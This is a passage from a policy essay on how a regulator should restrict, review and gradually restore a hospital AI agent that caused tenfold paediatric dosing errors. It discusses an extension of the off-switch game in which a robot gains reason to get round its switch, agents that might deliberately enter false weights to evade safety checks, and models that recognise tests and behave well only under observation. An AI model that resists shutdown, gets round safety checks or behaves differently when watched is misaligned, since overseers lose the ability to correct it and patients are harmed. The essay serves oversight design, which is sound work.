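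None of these changes happens just because a date arrives, so the fixed-weights objection defeats any rule that assumes the danger has declined by then. The objection doesn't apply to a sunset, which only requires someone to check what has changed.

### Reasons to set a date anyway

Under a sunset clause, a restriction ends unless the regulator renews it, so the regulator has to justify keeping it. To do that, it must find out whether the repair works or why there isn't one. Michael Jones, by contrast, had to request a hearing himself, and for years he apparently did not.

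However, an overworked regulator may miss the date, and the agent would then return to children's orders by default. The Clean Air Act reduces this problem by extending an order for two weeks once a lawsuit is filed. A rule for AI could similarly extend a restriction for a short period once the regulator requested a renewal, but any further extension would require a decision.

An end date also limits the losses from a mistaken order. Whether or not the drilling moratorium was a mistake, it suggests that such losses can continue after a ban ends. Perez reports that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. He also cites an article's figures of roughly 60,000 jobs lost along the coast and a fall of about 71% in deepwater permits. The oil spill must have caused some of this damage, so the figures probably overstate the moratorium's effect.

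The same could happen to a hospital on a smaller scale. If it hires staff to write children's orders and signs a contract with another provider, it may not want the old agent back even if the regulator was wrong about it. A sunset clause reduces this loss only if the restriction expires before the hospital has made those commitments.

Fixed terms have the advantage of making it easier to plan for the agent's absence. A hospital that knows the agent will be unavailable for exactly six months can offer a doctor a six-month contract. If the restriction instead expires after 60 days unless renewed, the hospital may have to plan for both the agent's return and a renewal. The regulator can reduce this uncertainty by publishing at the start what evidence it would need to lift or renew the restriction.

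### The off-switch game

Another argument for a time limit is that a system may have less reason to resist suspension if it expects to resume soon.

A simple model helps show when this would be true. In 2017 the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues published the off-switch game, in which a robot is considering an action but doesn't know whether a human wants it. The action's value to the human, *u*, may be positive or negative. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to let it continue or switch the robot off.

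Switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth the average value of *u*, written E[*u*]. If the human always allows good actions and stops bad ones, waiting is worth the average of *u* with every negative value replaced by 0. It can never do worse than the other two choices:

E[max(*u*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*u*], 0)

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. Waiting for the human's decision is worth 6, because the human prevents the bad outcome. The robot leaves the off-switch alone because that decision contains information the robot needs.

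This result depends on demanding assumptions. The robot must want what the human wants, be unsure what that is, and believe that the human usually judges correctly. If it were certain that the action was worth 10, it would gain nothing by waiting. Perez summarises the computer scientist Stuart Russell's similar view that only an agent kept uncertain about its objective will reliably let people switch it off.

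The original game says nothing about how long the robot stays off, but an invented extension can include this. Suppose the human makes the wrong decision 20% of the time, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 4.8 from good actions that go ahead, minus 0.8 from bad ones, or 4 in total. Suppose also that a robot stopped by mistake loses useful work worth 1 for each month that it stays off, while a correct stop loses nothing. The chance of a mistaken stop is 60% × 20%, or 12%, so a stop lasting *T* months makes waiting worth

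4 − 0.12*T*

Acting at once is still worth 2, so the robot does better by waiting only if a stop would last less than about 17 months. With a six-month limit, waiting is worth 3.28. With a two-year suspension it is worth only 1.12, so even a robot that shares the human's goals would have a reason to get round the switch.

The extension supports short suspensions, but it supports a cap much more than a sunset. A cap guarantees that the system will resume, while a sunset guarantees only a new decision. If regulators renewed nearly every restriction, a system that could learn this would expect a long suspension whatever date was on the order. But the public should refuse to guarantee the return of a system that is still dangerous.

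The argument also fails for a system that doesn't share human goals. Such a system might accept a short suspension because it could wait and carry on afterwards. Its cooperation would help the people switching it off but would not be evidence that the system was safe to switch back on. Perez describes a similar theoretical result by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, that patience can strengthen an agent's incentive to manipulate its off-switch.

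Alexander and Simon emphasize the difference between suspension and deletion more than the date a suspension ends. They suspect that advanced systems will cooperate less if people can delete them at will, and that switching off a cooperative system after some legal paperwork may be easier than fighting one that resists. Keeping the weights and stored state would provide much of this benefit even without an end date. Setting a date helps only if the system cares when it resumes and believes the date it is given.

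Benavoli and colleagues, whose work Perez cites, would give a shutdown command priority over every other objective rather than bargain with the system. They prove that no finite penalty can guarantee that a system never disobeys the command, because a large enough reward would outweigh the penalty. If developers could reliably give the command this priority, the length of the suspension would not affect whether the system complied.

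The argument matters for the hospital's agent only if it deliberately entered false weights, because an agent that misplaced a decimal point has no plan that a suspension would interrupt. Even if it did enter them deliberately, cutting its connection to the pharmacy software is a better precaution than offering it an early return.

### How long to restrict the hospital's agent

A comparison of costs can replace the fixed date. The regulator should keep the agent away from children's orders as long as

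orders per month × error rate × injuries per error × cost per injury > monthly cost of the restriction

The agent places about 1,667 children's orders a month, and one in 5,000 contains a tenfold error. Half of these errors cause an injury. Suppose an injury costs $300,000, including the harm to the child, and the restriction costs $20,000 a month in doctors' time and delays. The expected harm without the restriction is

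1,667 × 1/5,000 × 0.5 × $300,000 ≈ $50,000 a month

Suppose a restriction costs $20,000 a month, and without it the system would cause about $50,000 a month in expected harm at an error rate of one in 5,000. The restriction should continue, because the expected harm is two and a half times its cost. If a repair reduces the error rate to one in 50,000, the expected harm falls to about $5,000 a month, and the regulator should lift the restriction. The expected harm equals the cost of the restriction at an error rate of one in 12,500.

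The calculation assumes that the doctors who take over make no such errors. If they make one in 10,000 orders, the restriction prevents only half of the harm, worth $25,000 a month, and is barely worthwhile. The result also depends on the value assigned to an injury. If that value is below $120,000, the hospital should keep using the faulty agent, which many parents would find outrageous. They could fairly object that the children bear the injuries while the hospital saves the money. A regulator might therefore set a maximum risk to any child, whatever the restriction costs.

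The comparison can be used to estimate the cost of a badly chosen end date, although it does not include a date itself. Suppose the restriction has a fixed term of six months. If the provider replaced the converter in ten days and reduced the error rate to one in 50,000, keeping the restriction for the rest of the term would cost $15,000 a month more than it saved, or about $85,000 in total. If repairing the model took a year, the harm in each of the six months after the term ended would exceed the savings from lifting the restriction by $30,000, or $180,000 in total.

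The regulator would do better to lift the restriction on proof of repair and add a 60-day sunset in case nobody supplies any. It will still be uncertain when the 60 days are over. If *p* is the probability that the old error rate remains, and the alternative is the repaired rate, the expected harm from lifting the restriction is

*p* × $50,000 + (1 − *p*) × $5,000 a month

The expected harm from lifting the restriction exceeds the $20,000 cost of keeping it when *p*, the probability that the repair has failed, is more than one third. The regulator should therefore renew the restriction unless it is at least two-thirds confident that the repair has worked. If the provider has sent no test results after 60 days, its silence does not justify that much confidence.

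## Reviewing the restriction

If the provider sends the regulator its test results before the 60 days are over, somebody has to decide whether they are good enough. That decision may depend as much on the rules of the review as on the results.

### Who decides, and when

The provider knows the agent best but profits if the restriction ends. The hospital wants the agent back, although it would have to answer to parents if the agent failed again. The officials who imposed the restriction may be reluctant to admit a mistake. A court has none of these interests, but few judges could tell a good dosing trial from a bad one. A sensible compromise is to give the review to specialists at the regulator who had no part in the original decision, with an appeal to a court.

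If the regulator reviews a restriction only on fixed dates, a repaired agent stays restricted until the next review. If a repair is equally likely to be ready on any day, the average wait is half the time between reviews. Keeping a repaired agent away from children's orders costs $15,000 a month more than it saves, so the average wait would waste about $90,000 with yearly reviews and about $15,000 with reviews every 60 days. The regulator can shorten the wait by also holding a review whenever somebody presents new evidence. It still needs fixed dates because a provider, like Michael Jones, might go years without asking for a review, especially if the restriction affects only one customer.

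The hospital, other hospitals that use the agent, and patients should also be able to request a review. Patients might want a stricter restriction, for instance if they learn of an overdose in an adult. Requiring new evidence would stop anyone from repeating the same request.

### Who must prove what

The regulator should have to show its grounds when it first imposes a restriction, since a provider can't disprove a fault that nobody has described. At a later review, the provider should have to produce evidence of a repair, because it holds the agent's records and knows what it changed.

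That leaves the question of who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The answer can come from the same costs that determine how long the restriction should last. If the restriction costs *C* a month, the regulator should renew it when the probability *p* that the repair has failed satisfies

*p* > (*C* − $5,000) / $45,000

Here $5,000 is the expected monthly harm if the repair has worked, and $45,000 is the additional harm if it has not. At the hospital's cost of $20,000, the provider therefore has to show that the repair is at least two-thirds likely to have worked. This is more than a claimant has to show in an ordinary dispute over money, and it puts most of the risk of a mistake on the provider. In civil commitment the state bears that risk, because the person facing commitment could lose their liberty.

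### How much procedure is due

American courts use a test from a disability benefits case to decide how elaborate a procedure must be. Eldridge, a disabled worker, had received payments since 1968. In 1972 a state agency concluded from medical reports that he had recovered, and the government stopped paying him without a hearing. He could have asked the agency to reconsider and then had a hearing, but he went straight to court and argued that the government had to hold the hearing before stopping his payments.

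Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, ruled against him for a majority of six to two, seven years before his opinion in *Jones*. He told courts to weigh three factors:

- the private interest that the decision affects
- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take that interest away, and how far another safeguard would reduce the risk
- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard

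On the first factor, Powell reasoned that anyone who won later would receive all the missed payments, and that disability benefits, unlike welfare, did not depend on poverty. On the second, he thought doctors' written reports were generally reliable and seldom required officials to judge whether a witness was honest. On the third, he expected that hearings for everyone would use up money meant for people entitled to it.

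Justice Powell conceded that a final decision took more than a year. The parties disagreed about how often the agency's decisions were wrong, with figures ranging from 3.3% of all decisions to 58.6% of one group of appeals. Powell gave these figures limited weight, partly because claimants could add new evidence on appeal. In dissent, Justice Brennan called the majority's view of the hardship speculative. He noted that, according to the oral argument, Eldridge had lost his home to foreclosure and his family had to sleep in one bed.

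Powell did not reduce the factors to a formula, but a rough version is that a safeguard is worth having if

reduction in the chance of a mistake × cost of the mistake > cost of the safeguard

Suppose a one-day hearing costs $15,000 and reduces the chance of a needless 60-day renewal from 20% to 10%. If a needless renewal wastes $30,000 per hospital, the hearing saves each hospital $3,000 on average. The hearing is not worth holding for one hospital, but it is worth holding if the same decision binds 100 hospitals, because the average saving is then $300,000.

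A provider's interest is mainly financial, and most of the evidence consists of logs and test results, so it should usually be enough for the regulator to send the provider its evidence, consider a written reply and publish a reasoned decision. The case for an oral hearing is stronger when someone's honesty is in doubt, as with Cruise's account of its robotaxi. If the regulator suspects that the provider withheld written reasoning in which the agent planned to enter false weights, it should question the engineers in person.

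Users differ more in how long they can wait. A large hospital can have its staff handle children's orders again in the meantime, but a rural clinic with one doctor may have no safe substitute. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before officials stopped welfare payments, because recipients might have nothing to live on while they waited. The clinic has a similar claim to a quick hearing, while most other users could send written comments. Patients need to be heard for a different reason. The *Eldridge* test covers only the error of wrongly taking something away, but a child may be injured if a regulator wrongly lifts a restriction.

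The test would be strictest for an AI system that the law recognised as a person, because the system would lose liberty, the evidence against it would often be a prediction about its goals, and it could not correct mistakes while switched off.

### A hearing for an AI person

Alexander and Simon detail such a procedure in their proposal for suspending dangerous AI persons. AI persons would promise to tell a monitoring AI, which would not itself be a person, about any dangerous goals they noticed in themselves. One candidate for the monitor is Scientist AI, a design proposed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a highly capable system with as few lasting goals as possible. The monitor could suspend an AI person only for signs of danger listed in published rules. A mixed board would review the suspension, and the AI person could appeal against the board's decision.

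Each AI person would name a representative in advance, either a human or a specialised AI, because it would be unconscious during the hearing. The government would keep a register of these representatives, and the board would appoint one for any AI person that had not chosen. If security allowed, the AI person might instead attend in a virtual environment. The government would bear the burden of justifying the restriction at each later review, and it might also have to spend a certain amount each year looking for ways to repair the AI person. An AI person that had already done serious harm would face a trial with a higher burden of proof, since the court might order its deletion.

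The cost comparison supports their view of the burden. If counting an AI person's lost liberty doubled the monthly cost of a restriction to $40,000, the regulator should renew it only if the chance that the repair had failed was above 78%. Nobody knows how to price that liberty, but any value above zero raises the threshold.

Alexander and Simon accept that the scheme works only if people are willing to pay for it. They cite Anthropic's promise to preserve its models' weights as evidence that keeping suspended systems need not bankrupt a company. But storage is probably the cheapest part. If a thousand AI persons had the same fault, each one's representative might want a separate hearing. A joint hearing would be cheaper, but it would give each AI person less of the individual attention that due process is meant to provide.

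The board might also lack the expertise to disagree with the monitor or the provider. Nobody can reliably read a system's goals from its weights, so members would depend on explanations from one or the other. If they relied on the monitor that ordered the suspension, it would in effect be reviewing its own decision.

Another danger is regulatory capture, in which an oversight body comes to serve those it oversees. Human specialists may have worked for the provider or hope to. An AI member that runs on the same model as the suspended system might share its fault, or favour leniency because the board could review it next. Fixed terms, disclosure of such ties and a second monitor from another developer would help. The hospital's regulator also faces the risk of capture through its human members, but its task is easier because it can measure how often the agent gets a dose wrong.

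### How many clean orders show that a repair works

Suppose each order has the same chance *r* of a tenfold error, independently of the others. The chance that *n* orders contain no error is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *r* at which a run this clean would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *r*) ≈ −3. When *r* is small, ln(1 − *r*) is very close to −*r*, so

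*r* ≈ 3/*n*

If the trial contains one error, the bound rises to about 4.74/*n*. The figure 4.74 is the expected number of errors, *m*, at which the chance of seeing one or none is 5%. It comes from solving e⁻ᵐ(1 + *m*) = 0.05.

| Error rate to rule out | Orders needed with no error | Orders needed with one error | Time for a clean trial at one hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 12,500 | 37,500 | 59,000 | Nearly 2 years |
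| 1 in 50,000 | 150,000 | 237,000 | 7.5 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 474,000 | 15 years |

A year of 20,000 children's orders without a tenfold error rules out only error rates above about one in 6,700, which is not much lower than the old rate of one in 5,000. A hundred hospitals of the same size could place 300,000 children's orders in about eight weeks, but nobody should collect the evidence that way, because if the repair had failed, those orders would include about 60 tenfold errors, which would injure about 30 children.

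The regulator also has to choose which rate to rule out. At one in 12,500, the expected harm equals the cost of the restriction, so 37,500 clean orders would be enough for a regulator that compared only those two. A regulator that set a maximum risk for every child might insist on ruling out a rate of one in 100,000.

A demanding trial also rejects good agents. An agent with a true error rate of one in 50,000, well below the break-even rate, has a 47% chance of completing 37,500 orders error-free and about a one in 400 chance of completing 300,000 error-free. A trial planned from the start to cover 59,000 orders and allow one error would raise the agent's chance of passing the easier standard from 47% to 67%.

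The error rate can also be much higher for some patients than the average. Suppose 1,000 of the year's 20,000 children's orders are for newborns, and all four overdoses were among them. The error rate for newborns would be one in 250. A trial of 750 newborn orders without an error would be enough to rule out that rate, but a random sample would need about 15,000 children's orders to include that many newborns. The regulator should therefore test the system separately on orders for the patients most at risk.

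Knowing the cause can make the trial much shorter. If the unit converter was at fault, the provider can check its replacement on every weight from 0.5 to 100 kilograms in steps of 0.1 kilograms, which takes about 1,000 calculations. A model that reads free text can't be checked on every possible input.

### When simulated orders may count

Simulated orders injure nobody, so they are the obvious way to reach 300,000. They should count only if the simulation can reproduce the original problem, which the provider can check by running the unrepaired agent through it. In 300,000 orders, that agent should make about 60 tenfold errors. If it makes five, the simulation lacks whatever caused most of the errors, and a clean result for the repaired agent would be weak evidence that the repair worked.

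The provider also has to test the whole deployed system, which for the hospital means the agent with the converter, instructions and permissions it will have on the ward. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) reports that the same scaffold (the software and instructions around a model) raised one model to the top of a safety measure and left another's score unchanged. It recommends stating exactly which configuration produced each result.

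The orders must differ in substance, because the 3/*n* calculation assumes independent trials. Running one order under a hundred patients' names tests little more than running it once. The orders must also be new to the provider, because an engineer who adjusts the agent until it gets the four known overdose cases right may have fixed the error for those four drugs but not for a fifth. The regulator can guard against this by keeping a set of orders that the provider never sees.

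A repair can also cause new harm. An agent that has learned to avoid large doses may give some children too little medicine, so the trial should count underdoses. If the provider has retrained the model, the 180,000 clean adult orders came from the old version, so the new one needs its own adult trial.

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that conclusions from any test of behaviour rest on a finite set of interactions under a particular protocol. Even a careful trial therefore gives little evidence of how the system will handle a drug that the hospital starts using next year.

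### When the agent may recognise the test

A system that misplaces a decimal point by mistake should make the same error in a simulation as on the ward, but an agent that deliberately entered false weights might behave well whenever it suspects a test.

Psychiatric hospitals face a similar difficulty with a patient who behaves well only under observation. He may be pretending so that he can leave, or he may be better only while nurses make sure he takes his medicine. In either case, his record on the ward is weak evidence of how he would behave living alone, so doctors may try short periods of leave before discharging him. Regulators have an advantage over doctors because they can give copies of an agent the same order with and without signs of a test, and compare the results. But a patient may find it hard to keep pretending for months, and there is no reason to expect that an agent would.

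A model may be able to recognise a test without acting on that recognition. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could recognise tests. They collected 746 records of AI conversations and tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model which came from tests. For each model, they chose the questions that best brought out its ability, up to five from a list of 20. They scored the answers by AUROC, which is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1.

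The scores ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. Li and colleagues regard their method as giving an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted, although this assumes that the models answered honestly. Their samples of real use came from public sources and may not resemble use in a hospital.

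Evidence about whether models act on what they recognise is more mixed. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) studied three open models. They carried out the requested action in 15% to 30% of the responses whose reasoning showed awareness of a test, and in 39% to 46% of the others. That difference alone could reflect the kinds of request that looked like tests, but directly altering the models' internal signals of test awareness also changed how often they complied with harmful requests.

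The result of a similar intervention on Claude Sonnet 4.5 is more worrying for a regulator. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how Anthropic suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more. Some of its good behaviour in tests may therefore have depended on it recognising them.

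Other findings conflict with this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues' finding that models' statements about being in a test had little effect on their behaviour. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* reports that linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, mostly responded to the standard layout of benchmark questions and stopped working reliably when the layout varied. This weakens the evidence from probes, but it doesn't account for the experiments that changed behaviour.

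*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) recounts that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model said so often that it was in a test. That was probably the right decision, and a regulator should also be able to withhold a verdict for this reason. A model may also recognize a test without saying so. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* warns that monitoring a model's output will miss this, even if the model acts on what it has recognized.

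A perfect score on a safety test can be ambiguous. Britain's AI Security Institute tested whether models would continue an attempt already under way to sabotage safety research. Claude Mythos Preview did so in 7% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 3%, while Claude Opus 4.7 never did. Opus 4.7 may be safer, or it may have realised it was being tested, since the institute warns that models increasingly recognise its tests.

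The effect on the hospital's trial is easy to calculate. Suppose the agent recognises a share *q* of the simulated orders and always behaves well on those. Only the rest provide information about the ward, so the upper bound becomes

3 / ((1 − *q*) × *n*)

If the agent recognises 90% of 300,000 trial orders as tests, only the other 30,000 count as evidence, and the trial rules out rates of false weights above one in 10,000 instead of one in 100,000. If it recognises all of them, even a million clean orders would provide no evidence about false weights.

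Making the orders harder to recognise as tests helps. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that recognition depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario looked. A drug that makes no sense for the child's illness may therefore make a test easier to recognise than a missing hospital logo would. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, ran a version of their test without instructing the automated auditor to provoke sabotage. A regulator could similarly include ordinary orders that give the agent no incentive to enter a false weight.

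### What outside evaluators could add

The provider normally decides which results the regulator sees. An agent with a true error rate of one in 12,500 orders has a 5% chance of completing 37,500 orders without a mistake. If the provider ran ten such trials and reported only the best one, the chance of that trial being perfect would be about 40%. The regulator can prevent this selective reporting by requiring the provider to register every trial before it starts and report all the results.

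Someone still has to check that the provider has done so. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), outside evaluators are usually in a weak position. Developers choose who gets access and in what form. Many rigorous audits require more than sending a model questions and reading its answers, and researchers who look for faults risk losing access or facing legal threats.

Evaluators based inside a laboratory could do better. With full access, they could see failed trials as well as successful ones, read the agent's written reasoning and compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use. They could also suppress the internal signs that the agent recognises a test and check whether it started entering false weights again. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident had only six days on site and could probably have learned more with lasting access. In September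 2026 the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Dario Amodei's proposal for such evaluators, and Perez notes that Sam Altman committed OpenAI to it.

But an evaluator whom the provider can dismiss has a reason to soften its criticism. Perez would give both public authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence. It would also help if the regulator appointed the evaluators, paid them from a levy on providers and let them publish without the provider's approval. The evaluators would need access to the hospital too, since the provider has no record of how its agent works with the hospital's pharmacy software.

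### A staged return

A review doesn't have to end in either a full return or another 60 days of restriction. The hospital's agent could return in stages, as Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did. The stages might be these:

| Stage | What the agent may do | When it moves on |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | It writes children's orders that nobody carries out, while doctors write the real ones | 37,500 drafts without a tenfold error |
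| Checked orders | It places orders, but a pharmacist must approve each one | 20,000 orders with no more than one tenfold error |
| Limited use | It orders alone for older children, while pharmacists check a random sample and every order for a newborn | Six months without a ground for returning to an earlier stage |
| Normal use | It orders for all children, within the dose limit in the pharmacy software | No further stage |

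The drafts are valuable because they concern real patients, which gives the agent fewer clues that it is in a test, and because a wrong draft can't hurt anybody. Ten hospitals would produce 37,500 drafts in about ten weeks. In the second stage, the pharmacist should also look for false weights by comparing the weight in the order with the one a nurse measured on the ward.

Monitoring is useful only if the regulator decides in advance which findings would bring the restriction back. A rule that stops the agent after a single tenfold error in 20,000 checked orders would catch a failed repair 98% of the time, but it would also stop a successfully repaired agent, with an error rate of one in 50,000, about 33% of the time. Waiting for a second error reduces these false alarms to 6% and still catches 91% of failed repairs. Waiting is acceptable while pharmacists check every order, because they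 should intercept most of the errors. Once the agent orders alone, one tenfold error that reaches a child should bring the restriction back.

If the agent enters even one false weight, the hospital should stop the agent's orders for children the same day, because the entry would show that the agent still gets around safety checks. The regulator should also send the agent back to drafting orders if the provider changes the model or the converter without new tests, or if records of the agent's orders go missing. The hospital needs the authority to stop the agent without waiting for the regulator, which should then confirm or lift the new restriction within a few days and give its reasons.
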